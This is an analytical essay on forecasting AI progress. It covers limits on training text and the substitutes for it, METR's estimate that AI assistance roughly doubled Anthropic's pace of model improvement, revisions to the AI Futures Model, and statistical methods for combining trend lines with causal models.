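A 30-fold increase in the estimated stock of text moved the central date for the shortage by only four years, from 2024 to 2028. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts the growth of training datasets at 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate they grow 30-fold in 3.4 years. A forecaster could therefore be wrong about the stock by a factor of ten and still predict the date to within about two and a half years. According to the 2024 version of Villalobos and colleagues' paper, using private messages and closed social media would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would gravely violate people's privacy.

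Commercial choices also affect the date. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than is best for a given amount of computing power, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Epoch AI calculated that the text would last until 2027 if developers used five times the best ratio of text to model size, but only until 2025 if they used a hundred times that ratio. Meta had trained one version of Llama 3 at about ten times the best ratio.

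### Repeated and rewritten text

Leading developers rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders cannot check whether training text has already run out. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) says developers have exhausted the high-quality public text. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes similar remarks by Elon Musk and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who spoke of "peak data".

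Developers now commonly train on the same text more than once, mainly by repeating the best of it, according to *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025). Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured what this achieves by training small models on the same text up to 16 times and comparing them with models trained on fresh text. On the second pass, a token was worth 87 to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after roughly

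passes = 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model. That is about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. With five passes, the four repeats are worth two fresh passes, so the text does the work of three times as much. With ten passes, it does the work of 5.5 times as much.

Beyond some point, repeating the training text makes a model worse. For 500 million tokens of text, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves put the lowest error at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Within the range they tested, any further computing power made the model worse. When they held the text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Leading models are far larger, so the exact numbers may not carry over, but the trend suggests that larger models benefit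 from fewer passes over the same text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also describes errors rising again after too many passes, and tests ways of altering the text to prevent this.

Developers can also have a model write new training text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models on natural web text, model-rephrased text, and model-written textbooks. When the data budget was large, models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Models trained only on rephrased text were no faster, and those trained only on textbooks did notably worse.

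Leading developers may not see a gain that large. The natural text was unfiltered, so some of the gain probably came from improvements in quality that these developers already get by filtering. The largest model tested had 3 billion parameters, and the results suggested that larger models tolerate less synthetic text.

Researchers also worry about model collapse, a decline in quality when models train on the output of earlier models. Kang and colleagues found no sign of it with rephrased text, but mixtures containing model-written textbooks showed some of the patterns that the theory of model collapse predicts. They tested only one round of training on synthetic text, while the theory mainly concerns many rounds.

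Images, video and audio could add more data. Epoch AI estimates that they might triple the supply, and *AI in 2030* suggests tenfold or more, provided that the skills models learn from them are as valuable as those from text. The table shows how many extra years each gain would provide, assuming that demand keeps growing 2.7-fold a year.

| Source of extra data | Gain | Extra years | Already in the 2024 estimate? |
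|---|---|---|---|
| Better-filtered web text | 5× | 1.6 | Yes |
| Repeated passes | 3× to 5.5× | 1.1–1.7 | Yes |
| Images, video and audio | 3× to 10× | 1.1–2.3 | No |
| Mixing in rephrased text | 5× to 10× | 1.6–2.3 | No |

If the last two gains held in full, together they would delay the shortage by about three to five years but not prevent it.

### Practice problems and bought data

Reinforcement learning needs much less human text, because a model can make many attempts at a single problem. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems to train its R1 reasoning model, which generated trillions of tokens while attempting them. That is roughly 100,000 generated tokens for each human-made one. The generated tokens are not equivalent to the same amount of new human text, because the model can generate only what it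 can already produce at least occasionally.

This method avoids the shortage of text but requires more computing power, because the model has to run for every attempt. When software cannot check the answer, developers can use another model as a judge, but Epoch AI is uncertain how broad or lasting the gains from synthetic data will be.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limits on text are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. In its account, progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more internet text, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. This is Forethought's judgment, and developers have not published measurements of how much each substitute for text contributed.

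Developers have also been buying data. Fortune (2024) reported deals for text from Reddit and news publishers. In July 2026 the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost reported that AI companies were ordering old books in batches of 1,000 to a million copies, and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. A million different books of 100,000 words each would contain about 125 billion tokens, or 0.04% of Epoch AI's estimated stock. Buying books makes sense as a way to get high-quality text or knowledge that is not online, but it adds little to the total amount of text.

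Forethought separates these needs into quantity, quality and coverage. Coverage means examples of skills that the existing data do not show. For instance, a finished financial model does not show how an analyst built it. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build such models as demonstrations, and the startup Mechanize turns real software into practice environments. The 2022 and 2024 forecasts were about quantity, but much of this spending is on quality and coverage.

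### Sourbut's data account of time horizons

Sourbut proposed in May 2026 that the growth of AI agents' time horizons mostly reflects growth in relevant training data. In this model, an agent's failure rate on the small steps of a task falls as a power of the data, so its time horizon rises as a power of the data:

horizon = constant × data^k

On a logarithmic scale, the horizon then grows k times as fast as the data. Sourbut guesses that the practice data that developers generate by computer can grow perhaps tenfold a year for now, but does not estimate k. METR estimated in November that the time horizon is also growing tenfold a year, which would make k equal to 1. Sourbut expects growth in computing power, and so in practice data, to fall back to about fourfold a year, possibly as soon as 2026, and later to about 1.5-fold. With k at 1, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 3.6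 months to 6 months and then to about 20 months.

Unlike a plain trend line, the theory also predicts that skills will improve at different speeds depending on how much practice data is available for each. Sourbut expects practice in software and mathematics to transfer only weakly to fields such as medical discovery or robotics, so a forecaster should watch how fast developers collect data in each field.

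Some evidence already fits the prediction. METR's staff found that models did poorly on tasks that software cannot easily score, and Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics. But those fields may suit AI better for other reasons. By November METR's estimate showed no slowdown, though Sourbut had said only that one should come "quite soon".

The Llama models that Whitfill and colleagues tested are evidence against the idea that training data alone determines horizons. Meta trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, yet the larger models had longer horizons. Sourbut could answer that a larger model learns more from the same text, since the theory concerns the evidence an agent can use, not the number of tokens. That answer would make the theory harder to refute unless someone can measure usable evidence separately. Sourbut concedes that the theory does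 not directly explain why agents do better when they reason for longer without new training.

Because data, computing power and time horizons have all grown together, more years of the same growth would not settle the question. Researchers could instead train copies of one model with the same total compute but different amounts of practice data in one field, then measure their time horizons in that field and in an unrelated one. If Sourbut is right, the horizon in the trained field should grow by about the same percentage with each doubling of the practice data, and the horizon in the other field should grow much less. Developers could also compare the data they added in each field with later gains in that field, as Sourbut urges. The main difficulty would be deciding which data are relevant.

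### Where the limit applies

Human text is finite, as claimed, but the 2022 estimate of the stock was off by a factor of about 30. The shortage has not stopped progress because developers have found substitutes for new human text. They can repeat and rewrite existing text to stretch it by a limited amount, and they can use reinforcement learning to keep generating practice material wherever they can check the answers and pay for the computing power.

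Forethought's account implies that the limit on text has already reduced the gains from pretraining, and pretraining affects every skill, including those where software can check answers. Text can also run short in a particular language. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the world's web content, and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If that share applied to Epoch AI's estimated stock of usable text, about 4 trillion tokens would be Chinese. Chinese developers can also train on English, so the shortage limits models' knowledge of Chinese language and culture more than their general ability.

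A shortage still seems most likely to last for tasks without checkable answers. Paid experts can supply demonstrations, but they work at human speed and cost far more than scraped web pages. The shortage would matter less if models became much better at applying what they learn in programming to other work.

### What a forecaster could have done in 2022

*Will we run out of ML data?*, the researchers' own summary from November 2022, called the assumptions behind the dates unrealistic because they left out major improvements in data efficiency. After polling some colleagues, the researchers estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that is about a 5% chance by late 2026, although the risk should have been higher around the date when the text was predicted to run out.

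A forecaster who read "exhausted before 2026" as "AI progress slows before 2026" would have predicted something the researchers did not believe. A better forecast would have kept the existing trend as the central estimate, widened the range on the low side, and listed what developers might use instead. The 2022 paper had already named better filtering, synthetic data and more efficient learning, but not repeated passes over the same text, which turned out to matter a good deal.

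The forecaster could also have asked which skills depended least on human text. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with the rules deciding who won. Computer programs and mathematical answers can often be checked automatically too, so the forecaster had reason to expect AI to keep improving at programming and mathematics after the text ran short, and to be less confident about work that only people can judge. But no one in 2022 could have worked out from AlphaZero when developers would get the method to work for language models.

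## AI that speeds up AI research, and a causal model that underestimated it

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, this source of progress grows as AI improves, unlike training text, which runs short. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. The AI Futures Project had built a causal model around this feedback loop, but in August even its most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speedup that large below 4%.

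### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff to the assessment, which lasted from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It received free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no other payment. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR learned when most employees had gained access to the unreleased models, though it did not test those models itself. These dates allowed METR to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

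Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. When AECI rises in a straight line, time horizons grow exponentially, so a line twice as steep means their doubling time has halved.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
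|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| AECI, alternative analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions METR tried fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

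The overall judgment also rests on evidence the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the removed evidence. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety work.

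Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August it had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

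### AI's share of the speedup

An input that keeps growing at the same percentage rate adds the same slope to a logarithmic plot every year, so it cannot make progress accelerate. To explain the acceleration, METR had to find something that had changed.

METR had Anthropic's internal records of training compute, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Computing power could still have contributed, because researchers also need it for experiments, and Anthropic's spending on it was rising quickly in 2026.

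Hiring was harder to dismiss. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one of them said it was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but called this substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI were also redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

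The 80% applies only to the current pace. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI has since become the main reason progress has stayed fast.

### Other readings of the same points

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, gives a simpler explanation. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when the company began large-scale training of reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. If Anthropic merely adopted the same technique later, each company has had one speedup, and AI assistance need not have caused either. Progress at the frontier would also have doubled in pace only once, with Anthropic taking over the lead from OpenAI.

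This explanation fits the public scores well, and it would account for METR's view that AI was not the main cause in late 2025. But OpenAI has since reported another acceleration, this time in pretraining, the stage before models are trained to reason. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes results for 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed set of text from the company's own codebase. The models' error in predicting that text, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A late start on reasoning cannot explain this change. Larger training runs or better code data might, so the change is weak evidence that AI assistance was responsible.

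Another doubt is that Claude Mythos was so much better than earlier models that it might have been a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see one jump and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that view hard to maintain, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the points well. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached double the old pace only recently, but says noise is also a possible explanation.

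Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a while before late 2025, so comparing against that period would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Together, these doubts make a figure nearer 1.5 quite plausible, but they give much less reason to think that nothing changed.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model starts with METR's time-horizon line, but plots horizons against effective compute instead of dates. The forecaster chooses the horizon at which an AI would count as an automated coder, meaning that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The line then gives the effective compute needed to build such an AI.

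Next, the model projects computing power and research staff, both of which grow more slowly in later years. As AI systems get closer to the automated coder, they do a rising share of the coding. This speeds up research, so effective compute reaches the required level sooner than it would from those inputs alone. In a second phase, AI systems also surpass people in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and this speeds up research further.

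The remaining correction, for doublings that may get easier over time, depends on a single parameter. Thomas Kwa of METR reported in February 2026 that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The effect is probably so large because slightly harder doublings push the milestone into years when computing power is growing slowly, which delays it further.

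The forecasters agreed that this sensitivity was a serious weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that no one knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

### Three revisions in a year

The first version of the model, published in December 2025, put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the forecasters had come to expect less speedup from AI before coding was fully automated.

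In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the date earlier again and gave four main reasons. Three came from the trend line: a new version of METR's measure, new models on it, and a shorter estimated doubling time, which Kokotajlo had cut from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. The fourth was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo enough for him to lower the 80% horizon required of an automated coder from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

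| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August update added two other ways of setting the threshold for an automated coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and required an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be November 2027.

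All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. But the methods differed only in the endpoint they set, so their agreement could not reveal an error in the rest of the model, including the part that turns AI assistance into faster progress.

METR's report arrived less than three months later. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup of at least 1.7 by November. The new figure was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the fast-moving scenario the group published in 2025, although events as a whole were running more slowly than the scenario. The forecasters had become more cautious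 about this speedup in December 2025, before it surprised them.

How badly the model failed depends on METR's estimate. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so a result at the top of that range would have been much less surprising.

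### Why the size was hard to judge

Measurements of how much AI helps individual researchers and programmers had ranged from almost nothing to more than tenfold.

| Period in 2026 | Who | Speedup | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Developers in METR's study | 1.04× to 1.2× | Experiment |
| April | Anthropic staff | 4× | Survey, average answer |
| April to June | Anthropic researchers | More than 2× | Inferred from code output |
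| August | Engineers at AI companies | 2× | Kokotajlo's median guess |
| October | Anthropic staff | 12× | Informal Slack polls, average answer |

The experiment was the most rigorous method, but probably the poorest guide to what was happening inside Anthropic. METR (2026) warned that its estimate was likely a lower bound, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part or to submit the tasks where it would help most. The Slack polls had the opposite problem, because people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

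Kwa (2026) made the estimate from code output. Anthropic had reported that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. On that assumption, Kwa found that every standard economic model implied more than a twofold speedup for researchers, but others at METR disagreed.

Individual speedups also affect the pace of progress only through several steps, and Cotra works backwards through them. Suppose more training compute and better methods each contribute half of the growth in AI capabilities. To double the rate of growth while compute grows at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast. If methods contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

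If researchers and experiments matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive to double or triple output. Improvements also get harder to find, so the productivity gain must keep growing to sustain the faster pace. Cotra settles on a gain of roughly tenfold. This is close to the Slack polls' figure of twelve, but it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

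### Eight parameters instead of 33

Kwa built a simpler version of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. It does not use time horizons at all, and so avoids the parameter that moved the date by 21 years. If f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, people can concentrate on what is left, and

research output = (human labour / (1 − f))^α × (computing power)^ζ

Each person gets twice as much done at f = 50%, ten times as much at 90%, and twenty times as much at 95%. When f is high, a small error in f therefore produces a large error in the speedup, which is one reason a forecaster could identify this mechanism and still misjudge the size of its effect.

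Kwa deliberately chose conservative assumptions: automation never reaches 100%, doublings of the time horizon never get easier, and extra work on one task cannot make up for too little on another. Kwa also assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. The median forecast was that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in 2032. The date depended most on how quickly improvements in methods become harder to find and on how much more capable AI must become to automate the next share of the work.

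The simpler model is no easier to reconcile with METR's estimate. The next table gives the labour speedup needed to make methods improve two or three times as fast, for different values of α. It leaves out the effect of easy improvements running out.

| Exponent on labour (α) | Twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4× | 9× |
| 0.35 (top of Kwa's range) | 7× | 23× |
| 0.21 (middle of Kwa's range) | 27× | 180× |

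At the middle of Kwa's range, even the smallest entry, 27×, means AI has already automated 96% of the work. Either automation is years ahead of Kwa's forecast, labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or METR's estimate is too high. The dispute over whether researchers or experiments hold back AI research made little difference to a forecast of steady growth, but it now makes a very large difference.

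### The forecasters return to extrapolation

Lifland and colleagues could not settle on why their model had been wrong. They considered different parameter values and changes to the model's structure, and called the analysis highly preliminary. But they inferred that each recent one-point gain on the capabilities index must have multiplied AI's usefulness for research by more than earlier one-point gains did.

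They then used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Includes further speedup from AI? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through AI's research taste | No | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's reported levels of automation, extended | No | Late 2027 |
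| Staff's reported speedups, extended | No | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7× speedup in November 2026 | Yes | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. Recent progress has been so fast that the plain extrapolations account for most of that change. The causal model gives an earlier date partly because it adds further speedup. Also, in most of its surviving runs, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. When the forecasters kept only runs that also had a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the date moved later again.

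A line fitted to dates does not include this feedback. Refitting it would have picked up the steeper slope, as METR's updates did, but only after progress had accelerated. The line also gives no reason to expect the pace to keep rising or to fall back, which is the weakness the Lucas critique identifies in any relation fitted under an earlier regime. The AI Futures Model included the feedback before anyone had measured it at this size, and its forecasters could name the quantity that would show they were wrong. But knowing the mechanism did not tell them how strong it was, and anyone who trusted their August probabilities would have been overconfident.

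Earlier data could not have corrected the mistake. Kwa considered testing the simpler model on the years before 2026 but concluded that this was probably not feasible, because AI had automated very little research before 2025. METR's assessment is therefore nearly the first out-of-sample test of any such model, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind it.

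## How much weight to give a line whose drivers face limits

A forecaster who knows that a trend's drivers face limits still has to decide how far the forecast should depart from the trend. The ten cases give some guidance on which limits to take seriously. Forecasting research offers tested ways to combine an extrapolation with other knowledge, though mostly for shorter horizons and steadier quantities than AI forecasters care about.

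### The ten cases side by side

Balmer's formula and Bode's law form one case but have separate rows, because they turned out so differently.

| Case | How well the pattern fitted | Causal account at the time? | Known limit? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balmer's formula | Within one part in 40,000 | No | No | Still holds |
| Bode's law | Within 5% | No | No | Two successes, then 29% off at Neptune |
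| Moore's law | Five points | Partly, from 1975 | Yes: unused chip area, wavelength of light | Slowed in 1975 as Moore had reasoned; outlived the wavelength limits |
| Technology costs | Varied widely | Disputed (learning by doing) | Guessed cost floors | Errors grew roughly as a formula predicts; solar fell through the floors |
| World population | Typically within 7% | Yes | Yes: births | Growth peaked in the 1960s |
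| Phillips curve | Close over 97 years | Yes | Yes, from 1967: expected inflation | Broke down from the late 1960s |
| AI time horizons | R² of 0.98 | Very little | None with a date | Grew faster than the line |
| Algorithmic progress | Estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold a year | Yes, but weakly tested | Yes: growth of research effort | No slowdown anyone can measure |
| Computing power | Fairly steady | Partly | Yes: money, memory, electricity | Chip sales growth slowed; OpenAI's own growth did not |
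| Training text | Datasets doubled every 16 months | Yes | Yes: the stock of text | Developers found substitutes |
| AI-assisted research | Almost no early data | Yes, in detail | No; it pushes upwards | Stronger than the modellers expected |

Neither a close fit nor a causal explanation distinguished the trend lines that lasted from those that failed. Von Foerster's population equation and the Phillips curve both matched long records and came with sensible causes, but failed within about fifteen years of publication. Moore's line and Balmer's formula both lasted, although Moore had only five data points and nobody could explain Balmer's formula in 1885.

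Both of those accounts left out a factor that had hardly changed while the data accumulated, income in one case and expected inflation in the other. A forecaster can therefore list the conditions that have stayed the same throughout the data and ask whether any of them is about to change. For AI, the list would include rapid budget growth and competition between companies.

The known limits differ mainly in whether people could work around them. Chipmakers could replace their lenses and AI developers could get more out of the text they had, but nobody could use more than the whole area of a chip.

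The share of limits in the table that gave way would be a poor estimate of the chance that another limit gives way, because the cases are not a representative sample. Several are famous because of how they turned out. The five AI cases cover the same few years and companies, and none of them has finished.

### Combining two imperfect forecasts

A forecaster who has both a trend line and a causal model can combine their forecasts. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, objected to picking the better of two forecasts and discarding the other. The discarded one nearly always contains useful information, because it uses different variables or assumes a different relation between them. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, basing the weights on each set's past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either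 set alone.

Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger’s Contributions to Forecasting*, sets out their formula for the best weights, assuming that neither forecast is systematically too high or too low:

weight on forecast 2 = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors of the two forecasts, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. Forecast 1 gets the remaining weight. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* point out that two equally accurate forecasts each get half the weight, whatever the correlation.

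Suppose a trend line is typically off by 2 doublings and a causal model by 3, and we average the two forecasts with the weights that minimize the typical error. If their errors are unrelated, the causal model gets 31% of the weight and the average is typically off by 1.7 doublings, so including the less accurate forecast still helps. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the causal model's weight drops to 14% and the typical error is 1.96 doublings, hardly better than the line alone. At a correlation of two thirds, the causal model gets no weight.

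The best-known causal models in AI forecasting start from METR's time-horizon line, so if METR's tasks give a misleading picture of AI's abilities, both the line and the models will be wrong. A model built on company revenue or records of real research work might deserve more weight, even if it were less accurate, because its errors would be more independent of the line's.

Bates and Granger also combined two trend lines, one straight and one exponential, for the output of the gas, electricity and water industries. Clements describes a later recalculation in which, for every year from 1950 to 1965, the forecaster fits both lines to the data so far and predicts the next value.

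| Forecast | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 263.3 |
| Exponential | 84.4 |
| 16% straight line, 84% exponential | 78.8 |
| Exponential, corrected for its average past error | 77.0 |

The exponential was a much better forecast than the straight line, but giving the straight line a 16% weight still improved it, because the exponential was usually too high and the straight line usually too low. Correcting the exponential for its own past errors worked slightly better than mixing the two. The forecaster could have made that correction at the time, whereas calculating the 16% weight required the full set of errors, including ones that had not yet occurred.

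Weights estimated to be optimal often do worse than equal ones, a finding that *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes as the "forecast combination puzzle". One explanation is that estimating the weights adds errors, which can outweigh the benefit when the best weights are close to equal. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed over 200 works and found almost unanimous support for combining. Clemen also reported that forecasters do better if they ignore correlations when they estimate weights, even though correlations matter in the formula. But simple averaging is unlikely to help when all the forecasts rest on much the same information, according to Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) in *Forecast combinations*.

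Averaging can also dilute information that only one forecaster has, as Granger showed in later work that Clements summarises. Suppose five forecasters extend the same line, and a sixth has learned that chip deliveries will fall and so predicts two fewer doublings. The average drops by only a third of a doubling, but if the sixth forecaster is right about the chips, all six forecasts should drop by two. A forecast should therefore include the consequences of a well-supported limit, rather than average them with forecasts that ignore it.

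### Which way the causes push

Forecasters often know which way a cause pushes a trend but not how strongly. Armstrong and Collopy (1993), in *Causal Forces*, tested whether knowing the direction alone is enough to improve an extrapolation. They sorted the forces on a series into five types. Growth forces push the series up and decay forces push it down, regardless of its recent direction. Supporting forces reinforce that direction, opposing forces resist it, and regressing forces pull the series towards an average.

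Their forecasting system combined four simple extrapolation methods according to 99 rules, 23 of which used the type of force. When the trend agreed with the forces, the system extended it in full. When the two conflicted, it shrank the trend, moving the forecast towards no change.

Armstrong and Collopy took 126 yearly economic and demographic series and classified the forces driving each one, using only general knowledge. They dropped 22 series whose forces they could not identify. They counted another 25 as unclear because they disagreed, changed their minds or felt unsure. They had held back the last six years of each series, and they forecast those years both with and without the information about forces.

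| Series | One year ahead: median error without → with forces | Six years ahead: median error without → with forces |
|---|---|---|
| 79 with clear forces | 2.88% → 2.85% | 14.3% → 12.3% |
| 25 with unclear forces | 3.52% → 3.36% | 13.0% → 13.9% |
| All 104 | 2.98% → 2.85% | 14.3% → 12.5% |

Taking causal direction into account made little difference to forecasts one year ahead and a moderate difference to forecasts six years ahead. Where the researchers were unsure of the causal forces, using them made the six-year forecasts slightly worse, although the difference was not statistically significant.

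They also tested the simpler rule of not extrapolating a trend that moves in the opposite direction from what its causes would suggest. The recent trend did this in 20 of the 126 series. For those 20, repeating the latest value gave a median six-year error of 11.9%, compared with 19.9% for a standard method that extends the recent trend. In four other data sets, the rule cut long-range errors by about 43% across 723 forecasts.

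That second result is weaker than it looks because most of the 723 forecasts tested causal judgment only indirectly. Of these, 535 concerned US Navy staffing, where Armstrong and Collopy assumed that every trend ran against its causes. Another 95 concerned epidemics in China, where they inferred the conflict from a slowdown in the numbers. The other 93, on product sales and on economic and demographic series, tested causal judgment more directly, and the rule cut errors by 36% and 55% in those two sets. Only about a fifth of the economic forecasts involved a contrary trend, so the gain across all the economic forecasts was about 9%.

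A chip shortage would slow the rise of AI's abilities but not reverse it, so Armstrong and Collopy's system would probably class the forces as growth and extend the line unchanged. The rule is more useful if a forecaster applies it to the *growth rate*, which slower spending would push down and AI help with research would push up. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, call a series with such conflicting forces complex and recommend splitting it. For instance, stocks of goods in France grow with the economy, but managers try to keep them down. Armstrong and Collopy had suggested forecasting the size of the economy and the ratio of stocks to it separately.

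*Rule-Based Forecasting*, a later review by Armstrong, Adya and Collopy, found that under ideal conditions the full system's errors were a third smaller than those of an equal-weights average. Those conditions include a strong trend, a long horizon and good knowledge of the subject. AI forecasting certainly meets the first two, but knowledge of how strongly each driver acts is much less certain. Without good knowledge, the review found neither gain nor harm.

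### From a list of drivers to a set of scenarios

The forecaster can start by estimating how much of the line's growth each driver supplies. With computing power growing fourfold a year and methods improving threefold, computing power supplies 56% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Halving computing power's growth rate on that scale would lengthen the line's doubling time from four months to five and a half if methods kept improving as before, or to eight if methods slowed in proportion. The forecaster has to choose between these assumptions or keep both results in the forecast.

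The next consideration is when each limit will take effect. OpenAI's spending plans implied slower growth in computing power from about 2028, which is specific enough to use. Spending cannot grow forever, but a limit with no date is a reason to widen the forecast's range rather than lower its centre.

When a trend depends on a scarce input, the forecaster asks what could replace it, who is already working on a replacement and how long that would take. Chip-packaging plants, for example, take a year or two to build. No substitute can raise a share above 100%, so arithmetical limits like this deserve the most weight.

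The forecaster should look just as hard for things that could push growth up. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace, and according to Mowshowitz it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. Cotra notes that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra adds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whitfill and colleagues' slowdown model rules this out by assumption, so the forecaster needs a separate scenario for it.

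These answers define a few scenarios, one of which should always be that the trend line continues unchanged. The forecaster gives each scenario a weight and writes down beforehand which observations would change that weight.

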